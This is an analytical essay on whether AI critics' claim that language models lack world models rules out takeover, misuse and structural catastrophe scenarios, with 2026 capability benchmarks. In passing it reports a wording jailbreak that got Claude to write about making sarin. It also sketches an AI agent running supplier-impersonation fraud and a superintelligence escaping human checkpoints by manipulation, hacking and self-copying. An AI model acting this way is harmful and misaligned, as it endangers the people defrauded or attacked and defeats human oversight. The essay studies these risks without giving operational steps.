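# Which AI catastrophe scenarios world-model skeptics dismiss, and whether a missing world model rules them out

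## What world models are and why some critics say language models lack them

A world model is an AI system's internal representation of how some part of the world works, which lets it predict what an action would lead to. Several well-known researchers argue that the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have no world model, or only fragments of one. Some of these researchers also play down warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, the most famous of them, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). The two opinions can be combined into the argument that a machine cannot threaten a world it does not understand. Whether this argument works depends on what exactly the machine lacks and which catastrophe is in question.

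A language model is an AI system that its developers first train to predict text. The system receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the system slightly so that it gives a higher probability to the token that did come next. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, gives a typical figure of 30 trillion tokens of training text, or about 20 trillion words, which would take a person reading nine hours a day about 400,000 years to read. Developers then usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People may rate its answers, or a computer may run or check them if they are programs or mathematical proofs.

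An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. For example, an agent can book a flight by opening the airline's site, comparing fares, filling in the form and paying, whereas a chatbot can only describe how to do it.

### The three critics

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He developed the convolutional neural network, the basis of much of modern computer vision, and was Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025. He is a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, which builds world models.

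That gives him a commercial stake in the question. Before AMI Labs launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it was in talks that would value it at roughly $3.5 billion, and Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that it has since raised over $1 billion. In his slides for the lecture, LeCun says the company hopes to become "the main provider of intelligent systems" and advises scientists who care about human-level AI not to work on language models at all. But his opinion predates the company. He published the plan that AMI Labs now follows in a 2022 position paper, while he was at Meta.

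Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who first studied how children acquire language, has criticized neural networks since the 1990s. In a 2025 interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, he described a 1998 experiment in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they received. The training data contained only even numbers, written in binary. The networks handled new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so no training example had required a final 1. A person would have understood that the rule was to repeat the input. Marcus concluded that such networks are good at filling in between their training examples and bad at going beyond them, and he thinks the same of their much larger successors.

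Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has worked on AI and human cognition for four decades, is the most guarded of the three. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026), she told Riley that making sense of the world and dealing with novelty requires a world model, or a collection of them, and that she does not think language models have that capacity "yet".

None of the three critics thinks machines will always have this limitation. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain. Marcus told Hoffmann that the missing idea might come tomorrow or take a decade or more. All three are criticizing a particular kind of system, and a new kind could overcome the problem.

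### Three meanings of one term

Mitchell observes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (February 2025) that "world model" has become a buzzword without an agreed definition. To compare the definitions, suppose somebody's elbow knocks a cup of coffee off a table. Any current language model can finish the story by saying that the cup falls and breaks and the coffee spills on the floor. The critics all want more from a machine than the right sentence, but they disagree about what more it needs.

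LeCun wants a predictor. His fullest recent statement is LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with James Manyika of Google. A world model, he explains there, takes the state of the world at one moment and an action that the system is only imagining, and predicts the state that would result. In symbols,

s(t+1) = f( s(t), a(t) ),

where s is the state, a the action and f the world model. Give f the state "cup at the edge" and the action "push", and it should return "cup on the floor, broken". The value of having f is that a machine can run it without touching the cup. It can try out pushing the cup, leaving it alone and moving it to the middle of the table, compare the predicted results, and choose the action that ends in the state it wants. LeCun calls this planning by search. Agents that run on language models, in his account, skip the prediction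 and go straight from state to action, rather as a practised typist goes from word to keystroke.

LeCun's slides list "world simulators" and video generators among the things a world model should *not* be, although his own version is often described as a simulator. He gave an example that shows why in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI Labs. We can predict that a pen balanced on a hand will fall once the hand lets go of it, but not in which direction. A machine that tries to predict every detail wastes effort on the unpredictable ones. LeCun's machine should therefore predict that a cup will break and leave out where each shard will land.

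Marcus's idea of a world model is closer to a ledger. His fullest statement of it, the June 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities within some slice of the world. His examples include a database of people and their addresses, the list of characters and objects in a video game, and the board that a chess program updates after every move. In the case of the cup, the machine would need an entry for that particular cup, recording its location, contents and condition. When the elbow hits the cup, the machine would change the location from table to floor and the condition from whole to broken. If the owner asked for a refill ten minutes later, the machine would still have the entry and would fetch a different cup.

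Marcus is aware that he and LeCun may mean different things by "world model". In a footnote, he suspects that a function that only maps a state and an action to the next state will not be enough for general intelligence. He then partly withdraws the objection, granting that if "state" is read broadly, perhaps any sort of model would count.

Mitchell's standard for a world model is an understanding of causes. In a February 2025 essay, she describes humans' mental models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", which capture what causes what and so allow predictions. She borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer, and illustrates it with models of the solar system. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. You can use a map to find which planet is nearest the sun. With an orrery, a clockwork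 model of the solar system, you can also see where the planets will be relative to one another later in their orbits. Only with a simulator that includes gravity can you work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were five percent heavier.

The same scale applies to a cup pushed off a table. A look-up table contains the sentence "cups that people push off tables fall". A map contains the positions of the cup, edge and elbow, and something like an orrery can replay the usual fall. Mitchell's simulator can also answer new questions, such as what would happen if the cup were steel or the floor were carpeted, or whether a guest who knocked the cup off would feel obliged to apologise.

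A system can meet one of these standards and miss the others. An address database meets Marcus's standard but predicts nothing. A system that predicts the next state well would meet LeCun's even if no one could find a record of the cup inside it. Ordinary software has supplied Marcus's kind of world model for decades, so a language model without an internal ledger may still be able to use one through a tool, though Marcus considers web search, at least, only a partial remedy. The definition in the opening sentence requires prediction, as LeCun and Mitchell do, so it excludes a ledger that only stores facts, such as the address database. Evidence that a language model has or lacks one kind of world model is weak evidence about the other kinds.

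### The case that language models have none

LeCun begins his argument by comparing the amount of text used to train a language model with the amount of visual data a young child receives. Thirty trillion tokens at three bytes each make about 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and two million optic nerve fibres each carry about one byte a second, for a total of 1.1 × 10^14 bytes. The child has therefore taken in slightly more data than the model, all of it directly from the world. The arithmetic is right, but it counts raw signal, and one second of vision mostly repeats the second before. The comparison better supports the claim that the child's data are different in kind than the claim that the child has more data.

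LeCun spent years trying to remedy this by training the same sort of system on video, and for a mathematical reason he thinks it cannot work in that form. Only a finite number of tokens can come next in a text, so a machine can give each one a probability. No one knows how to write down a useful probability distribution over all the video frames that might come next.

LeCun adds that a language model does not search, because it produces one token after another and never compares possible futures. He concedes to Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are doing "a very primitive form" of search, but he describes them as no longer pure language models. How much of his criticism applies to the systems people use therefore depends on whether those systems count as pure language models.

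Marcus argues that language models lack world models because nobody can find in one the place where it stores everything about a given person, or the procedure that updates that record. He also argues that their errors are what one would expect from a system without such records. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen in chess cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game a reader sent him. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, then a leading OpenAI model, to make illegal moves within four and six moves.

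These models date from mid-2025, and the inference would be incomplete for models of any date. Illegal moves show that a model's representation of the board is unreliable, but not that it has none. The lack of a visible database also does not show that nothing is stored, since a neural network might spread its record of the board over thousands of units where no one would think to look.

Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, discusses the best-known search for a world model inside a network, which used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the type that underlies language models on 20 million sequences of legal moves, with no information about the board, the discs or the rules. It became nearly perfect at producing legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, which are separate small classifiers, to identify what was on each of the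 64 squares from the network's internal activity. Simple (linear) probes did badly, while more powerful ones were right about 98% of the time. But a powerful probe may compute the board position itself from any record of the moves, and Mitchell was not impressed by the result.

Then Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, trained the simple probes to sort squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty, and their accuracy rose to 99.5%. When he and his collaborators altered the network's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to match, so the network was using the information the probes had found. Mitchell and some colleagues tried and failed to refute the result.

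In 2024 a group of students found that the network produced its internal board from many local rules, each covering a few squares. Some of the rules contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right answer. Mitchell compares them to Ptolemy's epicycles because they predict well but would not carry over to a ten-by-ten board, whereas a person's understanding would. In February 2025 she concluded that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in language models.

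Mitchell's position is more modest than that of Marcus, who writes that language models never form a proper model of anything, though he too calls the Othello work the one solid result of its sort he has seen. The evidence Mitchell reviews supports her position better than his. Training on bare sequences of symbols can produce an internal record that tracks a small world and guides what the system does, but the Othello work does not settle whether it can produce a flexible, causal model.

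### Discrete symbols and everything else

At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, LeCun explained more clearly than before which kinds of data his criticism covers. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports him as saying that language models handle sequences of symbols well. They can write code and pass the bar exam. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as calling them "completely useless, essentially" for "real signals", such as video or industrial sensor readings. He made the same distinction in his April slides, which state that learning by predicting the next item works for text "and other discrete symbol sequences" but fails for continuous, noisy, high-dimensional data.

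A discrete symbol is one drawn from a finite list, like a letter, a digit or a command in a programming language. The gap LeCun describes covers everything else. He accepts that language models do well at computer code and mathematics, and he told Gamble that reasoning in these domains more or less consists of manipulating symbols. A critic who grants that language models are good at code cannot dismiss any catastrophe scenario carried out through software merely by pointing out that the models could not clear a dinner table.

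The scope of the concession is less clear. Much of modern life is conducted in symbols, including contracts, emails, bank transfers and warehouse orders, but LeCun named only code and mathematics to Gamble. He said that for everyday matters needing common sense or planning, language models are "just never going to get there". His slides also list financial data among the continuous kinds of data that current AI cannot handle. Even an email, which is made of symbols, can have effects outside them, such as offending the colleague who reads it.

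LeCun's two complaints are also in tension, because they have different implications for agents that work only on computers. Such agents should largely avoid a problem caused by the type of data, but a failure to predict the results of actions should affect an agent that deletes files as much as a robot that drops cups. He told his audience at Brown that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, and he made no exception for software.

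Marcus seems to reject the boundary, since his favourite example is chess, a discrete game with 64 squares, six kinds of piece and rules that have long been stable. He finds the models' clearest failures there. The two men agree that language models lack world models but disagree about where the lack should show.

### Societies and minds

For all of the critics, a world model covers more than physics. LeCun's hierarchy of abstractions runs from particles and molecules through cells and organisms to individuals and societies. Marcus includes the motives of the people in a story. In 2014 he proposed a test in which a machine watches a new film and explains why the characters acted as they did and which lines are funny. Mitchell counts intuitive psychology alongside intuitive physics and biology. Her example is a street scene with a woman on a phone, a man and a dog, in which a driver has to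 guess who is with whom and what each will do if somebody honks.

*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) centres on the argument that a world model must cover social and mental life as well as the physical world if it is to keep an AI safe. Worden writes that most descriptions of world models focus on the physical world, although the unforeseen effects of an AI's actions fall just as much on the human social world. He counts Marcus's definition among the physical ones, which is a little unfair because Marcus's essay also discusses people's motives. Worden's main point stands, and it makes the phrase "no world model" ambiguous, since a machine might be very bad at predicting how physical objects behave but good at predicting what a tired clerk will do with a plausible invoice, or the reverse.

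### Three families of catastrophe

Warnings about AI vary. In a takeover scenario, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity or wipe it out, against human wishes. Many versions involve a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task.

In a misuse scenario, people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, for instance by getting its help to design a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. The AI doesn't need aims of its own, because the attackers supply them.

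In a structural scenario, the way people build AI into institutions, markets and weapons causes great harm that no single AI or attacker intends. An army might let unreliable software pick its targets, or a government might hand so many decisions to AI that its officials can no longer take them back.

A missing world model does not obviously make all of these less likely. LeCun himself warned at Brown that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". Marcus considers the lack of world models a safety problem in itself. His example is Anthropic's instruction to its Claude model not to provide information that could help someone make chemical weapons. The researcher Adam Gleave reported that a simple trick of wording got the model to produce page after page on making sarin, a nerve agent. Marcus argued that Claude could not reliably follow the rule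 because it could not connect the rule's words with any model of human biology or of the conversation it was in.

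## How to tell whether a scenario depends on a missing world model

The argument that a machine cannot threaten a world it does not understand has three premises. Let W be a competence that critics say language models lack, and S a catastrophe scenario.

1. Language models lack W.
2. S needs W, so nothing can bring S about without it.
3. Language models will go on lacking W throughout some period, say the next ten years.

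So language models will not bring about S in the next ten years.

The argument is valid, so if its premises are true, its conclusion must be too. Suppose a language model did bring about S five years from now. It would have W, because S needs it, and it would also lack W, because five years from now is within the period, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't use the premise that language models lack W today. Today's failures matter only as evidence that the lack will last, so a critic who only demonstrates them has not yet argued for the conclusion.

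W also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. Physical competence is the ability to predict and plan events among material objects, as in driving, handling tools or running a laboratory, while digital and social competence is the same ability applied to software, institutions and human minds. A language model may have one without the other. The argument also fails if it treats being unreliable at W as having no W at all, because a scenario may need only a rough version of the skill.

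Even if every premise is true, the conclusion covers only language models. To conclude that AI in general will not bring about S, a skeptic would also have to assume that no other kind of AI will acquire W in the period. LeCun would find this hard to assume, since his company is trying to build machines that have W.

### What usually goes unsaid

In their work on world models, the critics mostly argue that AI systems lack one. LeCun, for example, calculates how much data the optic nerve carries, and Marcus points to chess games. The critics seldom take a particular catastrophe and show which part of it would require a world model.

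People often leave premises unstated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 1,943 conclusions analyzed, 76% relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated almost all their factual claims but left about a third of their causal claims implicit, and "S needs W" is a causal claim. These figures cover both alarmed and skeptical guests, so skeptics are not the only ones who leave premises out.

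The guests stated 95% of their forecasts, and LeCun says openly that language models will never get there. But he doesn't count a language model joined to a search procedure as a pure language model, so his forecast may not cover the systems that companies will be selling in ten years. Marcus doesn't give a date.

The period a scenario covers matters a great deal. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) consider the objection that larger language models will not learn to plan, and cite Marcus as a prominent example of someone who makes it. They reply that the objection may bear more on the next few decades than on the next few millennia, the period they are concerned with. A critic could fairly answer that governments plan for the next few decades. But evidence that supports the objection over ten years may not support it over fifty, so the critic needs to say which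 period is meant.

### Five denials and three reasons

A dismissal is a public statement that a named scenario is impossible, very unlikely, far off, survivable or not worth attention. Each of these claims leaves different possibilities open.

| What the speaker denies | In plain words | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It cannot happen. | Nothing of the scenario remains. |
| Likelihood | It almost certainly won't happen. | There is a small risk. |
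| Date | It won't happen soon. | It happens later. |
| Severity | It won't kill everyone. | It kills a great many people. |
| Priority | Other problems matter more. | The scenario is as likely and as bad as the warnings suggest. |

Evidence that a scenario wouldn't kill everyone doesn't show that the scenario is impossible. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes his team's attempt to work out how an AI could kill every human being. They concluded that even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not be enough. A newspaper summary such as "AI nuclear war won't wipe us out" could wrongly reassure readers.

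Saying that a catastrophe will not happen is a much weaker claim than saying there is no risk of it. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* that he sees a substantial risk of an AI apocalypse within about a decade but does not claim that one will happen. He adds that more than one science professor critical of his views has had serious difficulty with this distinction.

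A speaker may also deny a scenario because they think the AI would be incapable of the harm, would have no motive to do it, or could be contained by people. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post, has similar categories and cites a British poll of people who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe below 1%. In that poll, 34% said AI would not be able to defeat humanity, 35% said it would not want to, and 61%, the most common answer, said something else would destroy civilization first.

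Of these reasons, only incapacity can rest directly on a missing world model. A machine could understand the world very well and still wish us no harm or have a reliable off switch. A missing world model might also affect motive and containment, because a machine with no picture of the world may be unable to want anything in it, and one that cannot predict what its guards will do may be easier to contain. But both of these effects would follow from the machine's incapacity.

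In an April 2024 interview with El País, Mitchell disputed both the likelihood and the priority of the risk. She called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said that focusing on it draws attention away from things that matter now. She thought that outcome unlikely because she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. She was questioning the system's motives while granting it full understanding.

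Most of LeCun's reasons also don't depend on a missing world model. Koçak and colleagues break down the case he made in one podcast episode, that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, into fifteen premises. Only two concern what a language model cannot do, and both are about biological and chemical weapons. Most of the others are about gradual progress, guardrails, the absence of a drive to dominate, and good AIs that would fight bad ones. When the researchers compared this case with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks no one can control a superintelligence permanently, they found three basic disagreements. The two men differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could make a catastrophe recoverable, and whether the usual history of countermeasures applies when there is no second chance. LeCun could be right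 about all three even if he is wrong about world models.

### Three popular arguments against existential risk

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed three arguments that skeptics often make in the media. The paper uses "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction. None of the three arguments depends on AI lacking a capability.

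According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction takes attention away from the harm AI does today because it feeds hype, lets technology executives dominate policy and draws politicians towards imaginary future systems. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. They point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. The argument is that extinction risk should not get priority, and no discovery about what language models understand would affect it.

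The premise of the Argument from Human Frailty is that AI threatens our existence only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, greed or malice. On this argument, we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so we don't need to spend much on studying takeover by a superintelligence. The reply is that the premise becomes trivial if every decision that ends badly counts as frailty, and that we may have to study takeover to find out which failings matter.

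The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that even if a superintelligence could exist and have goals that conflict with ours, people would have to build it, give it control of resources, automate the whole economy and let it access weapons of mass destruction, and they could stop at any of these points or switch it off afterwards. Swoboda and colleagues think that relying on the later checkpoints underestimates a superintelligence, which could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint. But stopping there depends on people recognizing the danger in advance and cooperating, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

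This argument comes closest to claiming that the AI is incapable, because one version stresses that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips. But it would need them because the economy isn't fully automated, not because it lacks understanding. A world-model skeptic could still use the argument. The reply to the later checkpoints assumes an AI that excels at trading, persuasion and hacking, because a superintelligence does so by definition. An AI that could not predict how people or software would respond might well get stuck at a checkpoint.

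The paper covers only the arguments its authors believed to be the most popular, and elsewhere skeptics do argue that AI lacks the necessary abilities. Koçak and colleagues found ten podcast guests who argued, in essence, that today's AI is narrow and that general intelligence may need major breakthroughs. The researchers summarize these guests as concluding that an AI catastrophe is "not imminent or credible". The premises support the claim that a catastrophe isn't imminent, but the claim that it isn't credible would need a separate argument.

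### A test for dependence

A scenario depends on a competence if it fails when the AI lacks that competence and no person, tool or paid service can supply it. You can check this by listing the scenario's steps and asking what someone or something must predict at each one. The next question is whether the AI could get that prediction, or the skill based on it, from elsewhere. The last is whether the AI can try again after a failure.

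Retrying can make an AI likely to succeed even if each attempt will probably fail. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and n attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An AI that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. If the first failure prevents further attempts, its chance stays at 1%.

Online fraud is far from a catastrophe, but its simple structure makes it a useful example. An AI agent looks for a company that pays a regular supplier, writes to the accounts department in the supplier's name to say the supplier has changed banks, and answers any questions from the clerk. When the money arrives, somebody has to move it on before the bank can take it back.

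The agent needs to predict what a clerk will believe and what will make a bank suspicious, but not how any object will move. It can pay criminals for lists of targets or to launder the money. If the clerk sees through the letter, the agent can write to another company, although a bank that catches one attempt may block the rest. The agent needs only crude social competence, because it can succeed by fooling one clerk in a hundred.

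Extinction scenarios need something like a factory that makes spare parts for the power stations supplying an AI's computers and runs with no humans anywhere. In his Scientific American article, Vermeer names four things an AI would need in order to kill everyone: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. The last matters because society would collapse before everyone was dead, and the AI would still have to kill the survivors.

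This scenario depends heavily on physical competence. Ordinary industrial automation could run much of the factory when nothing goes wrong, but belts fray, pallets jam, and water gets into electrical cabinets. The AI has to predict whether a jammed pallet will slide or topple when a robot pulls it, and repair the robot if the prediction is wrong. No engineers or parts suppliers are left to help. The AI can try again after a small failure, but it may not recover from a fire that cuts off its electricity.

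The factory doesn't require the language model itself to have that competence, as long as some available machine does. A language model could use another AI to control the robots, much as it now uses a web browser. If LeCun's company succeeds in building machines that understand the physical world, those machines may supply the competence he says language models lack.

Most catastrophe scenarios fall between the fraud and the factory, and versions of the same scenario can differ in whether they depend on a missing world model. For example, an AI that wants everyone dead has to replace its engineers, while one that wants control over humanity can keep them at work.

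### How much safety a missing competence buys

A simple formula, made up here for illustration, shows how much depends on the answer. Let R be the risk of catastrophe over some period, supposing that AI has the competence W. Let q be the probability that W stays missing, and d the share of R that depends on W. With probability 1 − q the competence arrives and the risk is R. With probability q it stays missing, and only the part of the risk that can do without it remains, which is R(1 − d). Adding the two cases gives

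remaining risk = (1 − q)R + qR(1 − d) = R(1 − qd).

Suppose R is 10% and a critic is 90% sure that W will stay missing. If nine tenths of the risk depends on W (d = 0.9), the remaining risk is 1.9%. If only a fifth of it does (d = 0.2), the remaining risk is 8.2%. In the second case, even proof that W will stay missing would lower the risk only to 8%, so settling what language models understand would make little difference to the risk.

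The formula applies a more general point from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. When an expert estimates the probability of a disaster, the estimate holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, a report gives the chance of a disaster as one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. An argument that a disaster is impossible could also be flawed. In the 1.9% case above, more than half of the remaining risk comes from the one chance in ten that W arrives after all.

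Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument for safety reduces the doubt left by the first. So a skeptic who doubts language models' abilities and also trusts people to contain them has a stronger case than one who relies on either argument alone. But the two arguments are not fully independent, because an AI that turns out to be more capable than expected will probably also be harder to contain.

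The formula so far treats a missing competence as pure protection. It can also cause harm, since an agent that misjudges the consequences of its actions may do great damage by accident if people have put it in charge of something important. Let a be the probability of such a catastrophe if W stays missing. The remaining risk, as long as these figures are small, is then about

R(1 − qd) + qa.

If a is 1%, the 8.2% rises to 9.1%. The missing competence makes the world more dangerous on balance whenever a is greater than Rd, which is 2% here. That comparison does not depend on the probability q, so a critic can't tell whether to be relieved just by becoming more confident that language models will never understand the world.

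## What language models can and cannot do in late 2026

The probability q that language models will continue to lack a competence depends on the competence. They are already strong at working with symbols. Most were close to hopeless at handling physical objects until the summer of 2026, but the best have improved quickly since then.

### Mathematics and paid work

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. One was how quickly two large n-by-n tables of numbers can be multiplied. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps, and researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Many researchers had expected it to be 2.

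A month earlier, the company's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). They also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems probably have no fast algorithm that does even slightly better than the standard approximations. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

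These proofs are hard to reconcile with Marcus's view that neural networks are bad at going beyond their training examples. LeCun can accept them, since he already grants that language models do well at mathematics. Mistakes also do unusually little harm in mathematics. A proof-checking program such as Lean can verify every step, so a system can fail a thousand times in private and waste only computing time.

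Tests based on paid work are harder to pass. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

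This score counts against LeCun's claim that almost no agent can predict the results of its actions, since an agent that couldn't predict how its actions would change a file could hardly finish two fifths of these projects. But the index leaves out physical work, projects that involve dealing with people, and work whose success only shows later, such as improving a website's search ranking. The score is therefore good evidence of digital competence, but experiments on persuasion are more useful for judging social competence, for which the score is only weak evidence.

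Agents have also become better at operating ordinary software through the screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### Looking for a world model inside the network

Good results do not reveal how a system gets them, and a critic may suspect a large stock of shortcuts. The simple probes used on the Othello network show how researchers can check. After each move they copied the network's internal activity at one layer, a list of 512 numbers that can be called h. For every square, a probe then gives each possible content k ("mine", "yours" or "empty") a score:

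score(k) = w(k) · h + b(k).

For each possible content of a square, the probe multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. It picks the content with the highest score. The researchers fitted the weights on some games and tested them on others. A probe this simple can't reconstruct an Othello board from a list of moves, so if it reads the board correctly, the network must have computed most of the board state itself. The labels "mine" and "yours" worked where "black" and "white" had failed because the network predicts moves for both players in turn. Its predictions depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, and that changes with every move.

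To change the network's internal representation of the board, and so its moves, the researchers shifted h in the direction of the weights for "yours" on a square that had been "mine".

Some of the best evidence about the large models of 2026 comes from how they play unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games whose goals the player must work out by exploring. R&D World reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it, every leading model scored below 1%, although people could solve every game. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9%, using OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves.

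Those notes are close to the ledger Marcus wants, and because the rules in them can be used to predict what a move will do, they also serve as LeCun's function f. For somebody worried about what an agent can do, it makes little difference whether the world model is in the notes or in the network, though a critic could object that it is only in the notes. It matters more that the games, like chess and Othello, are made of discrete symbols.

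Part of the case against comes from a much simpler game, which Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) invented for *Why We Need World Models for AGI*. The game starts with a row of five numbers, and players take turns doubling or halving one of them. One player wins by shrinking the row to a single number, and the other by pushing the total above 20. A small learning program that had practised in a simulator won 79% of its games against three language models, which won 11%. The language models lost track of the total and tried to change numbers that were no longer there.

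The contest was lopsided because the language models were old (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and their opponent had trained for 30,000 games. A language model had also turned the written rules into the simulator in which the winner trained. So a system that cannot maintain a consistent world model internally may still be able to write one as a program and use it.

Alaswad and colleagues have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the game. Training a model to predict text doesn't force its representation of the world to stay consistent. Text also describes causes, intentions and sequences of events well, but seldom gives exact speeds, distances or forces. A model that learned about the world from text should therefore be able to state that a heavy ball tips a seesaw, but be bad at predicting whether a particular ball will tip a particular seesaw.

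### Predicting a chain reaction

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models on pictures of contraptions made of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes. Somebody pushes a ball, and the model has to predict which people will be hit. The pictures come in pairs that differ in one measurement, by just enough to change whether one person is hit. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw, with spikes above a person on the ground. If the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide, the spikes come down. If it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't move. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, described a plausible chain reaction but got both pictures wrong.

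A model that gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair is right half the time about the person whose fate changes. On the full set of 427 pairs, four Claude models scored 57–61%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 75%, but predicted everyone's fate correctly in both pictures for only about 40% of pairs. Supplying the exact positions as text helped the Claude models little, so misreading the pictures explains few of their errors. When Ferrara wrote out the calculation that decides the outcome, including speeds that a still picture can't show, the strongest models' scores rose to 80–92%.

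Mitchell separates a simulator from an orrery by asking what follows when one quantity changes, and the models mostly fail at such questions. But Ferrara did not test people, who might not do well either. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a video test in which people saw about a second and a half of a scene and judged whether two objects would touch. They were right 74% of the time, and 69% of the time for dominoes, where guessing would be right about half the time.

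The models also had no access to tools. Claude Opus 5.5 could not predict what the seesaw would do, but it wrote most of the code for Ferrara's simulations, using an existing physics library. An agent with such a library could often calculate outcomes it could not predict without it, provided it knew the measurements and had time to run the program.

### Robots

Current language models accept images as well as text, so researchers can show them images from a robot's camera and let them choose where its arms should go. The usual alternative is a robot policy, a system that learns from recordings of robots at work and turns images directly into movements.

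*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) compared language models with robot policies on 42 simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5%, more than any of the 40 published robot policies, the best of which reached 19.3%. The researchers gave Astra no robot training, though OpenAI may have. GPT-5.5's score was consistent with LeCun's claim in July 2026 that language models were useless for real signals, but Astra's score made that claim out of date two months later.

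Astra's success rate varied widely by task. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while no robot policy reached 1%. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best robot policy. In one attempt, it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. On tasks that required precision, it succeeded 4% of the time.

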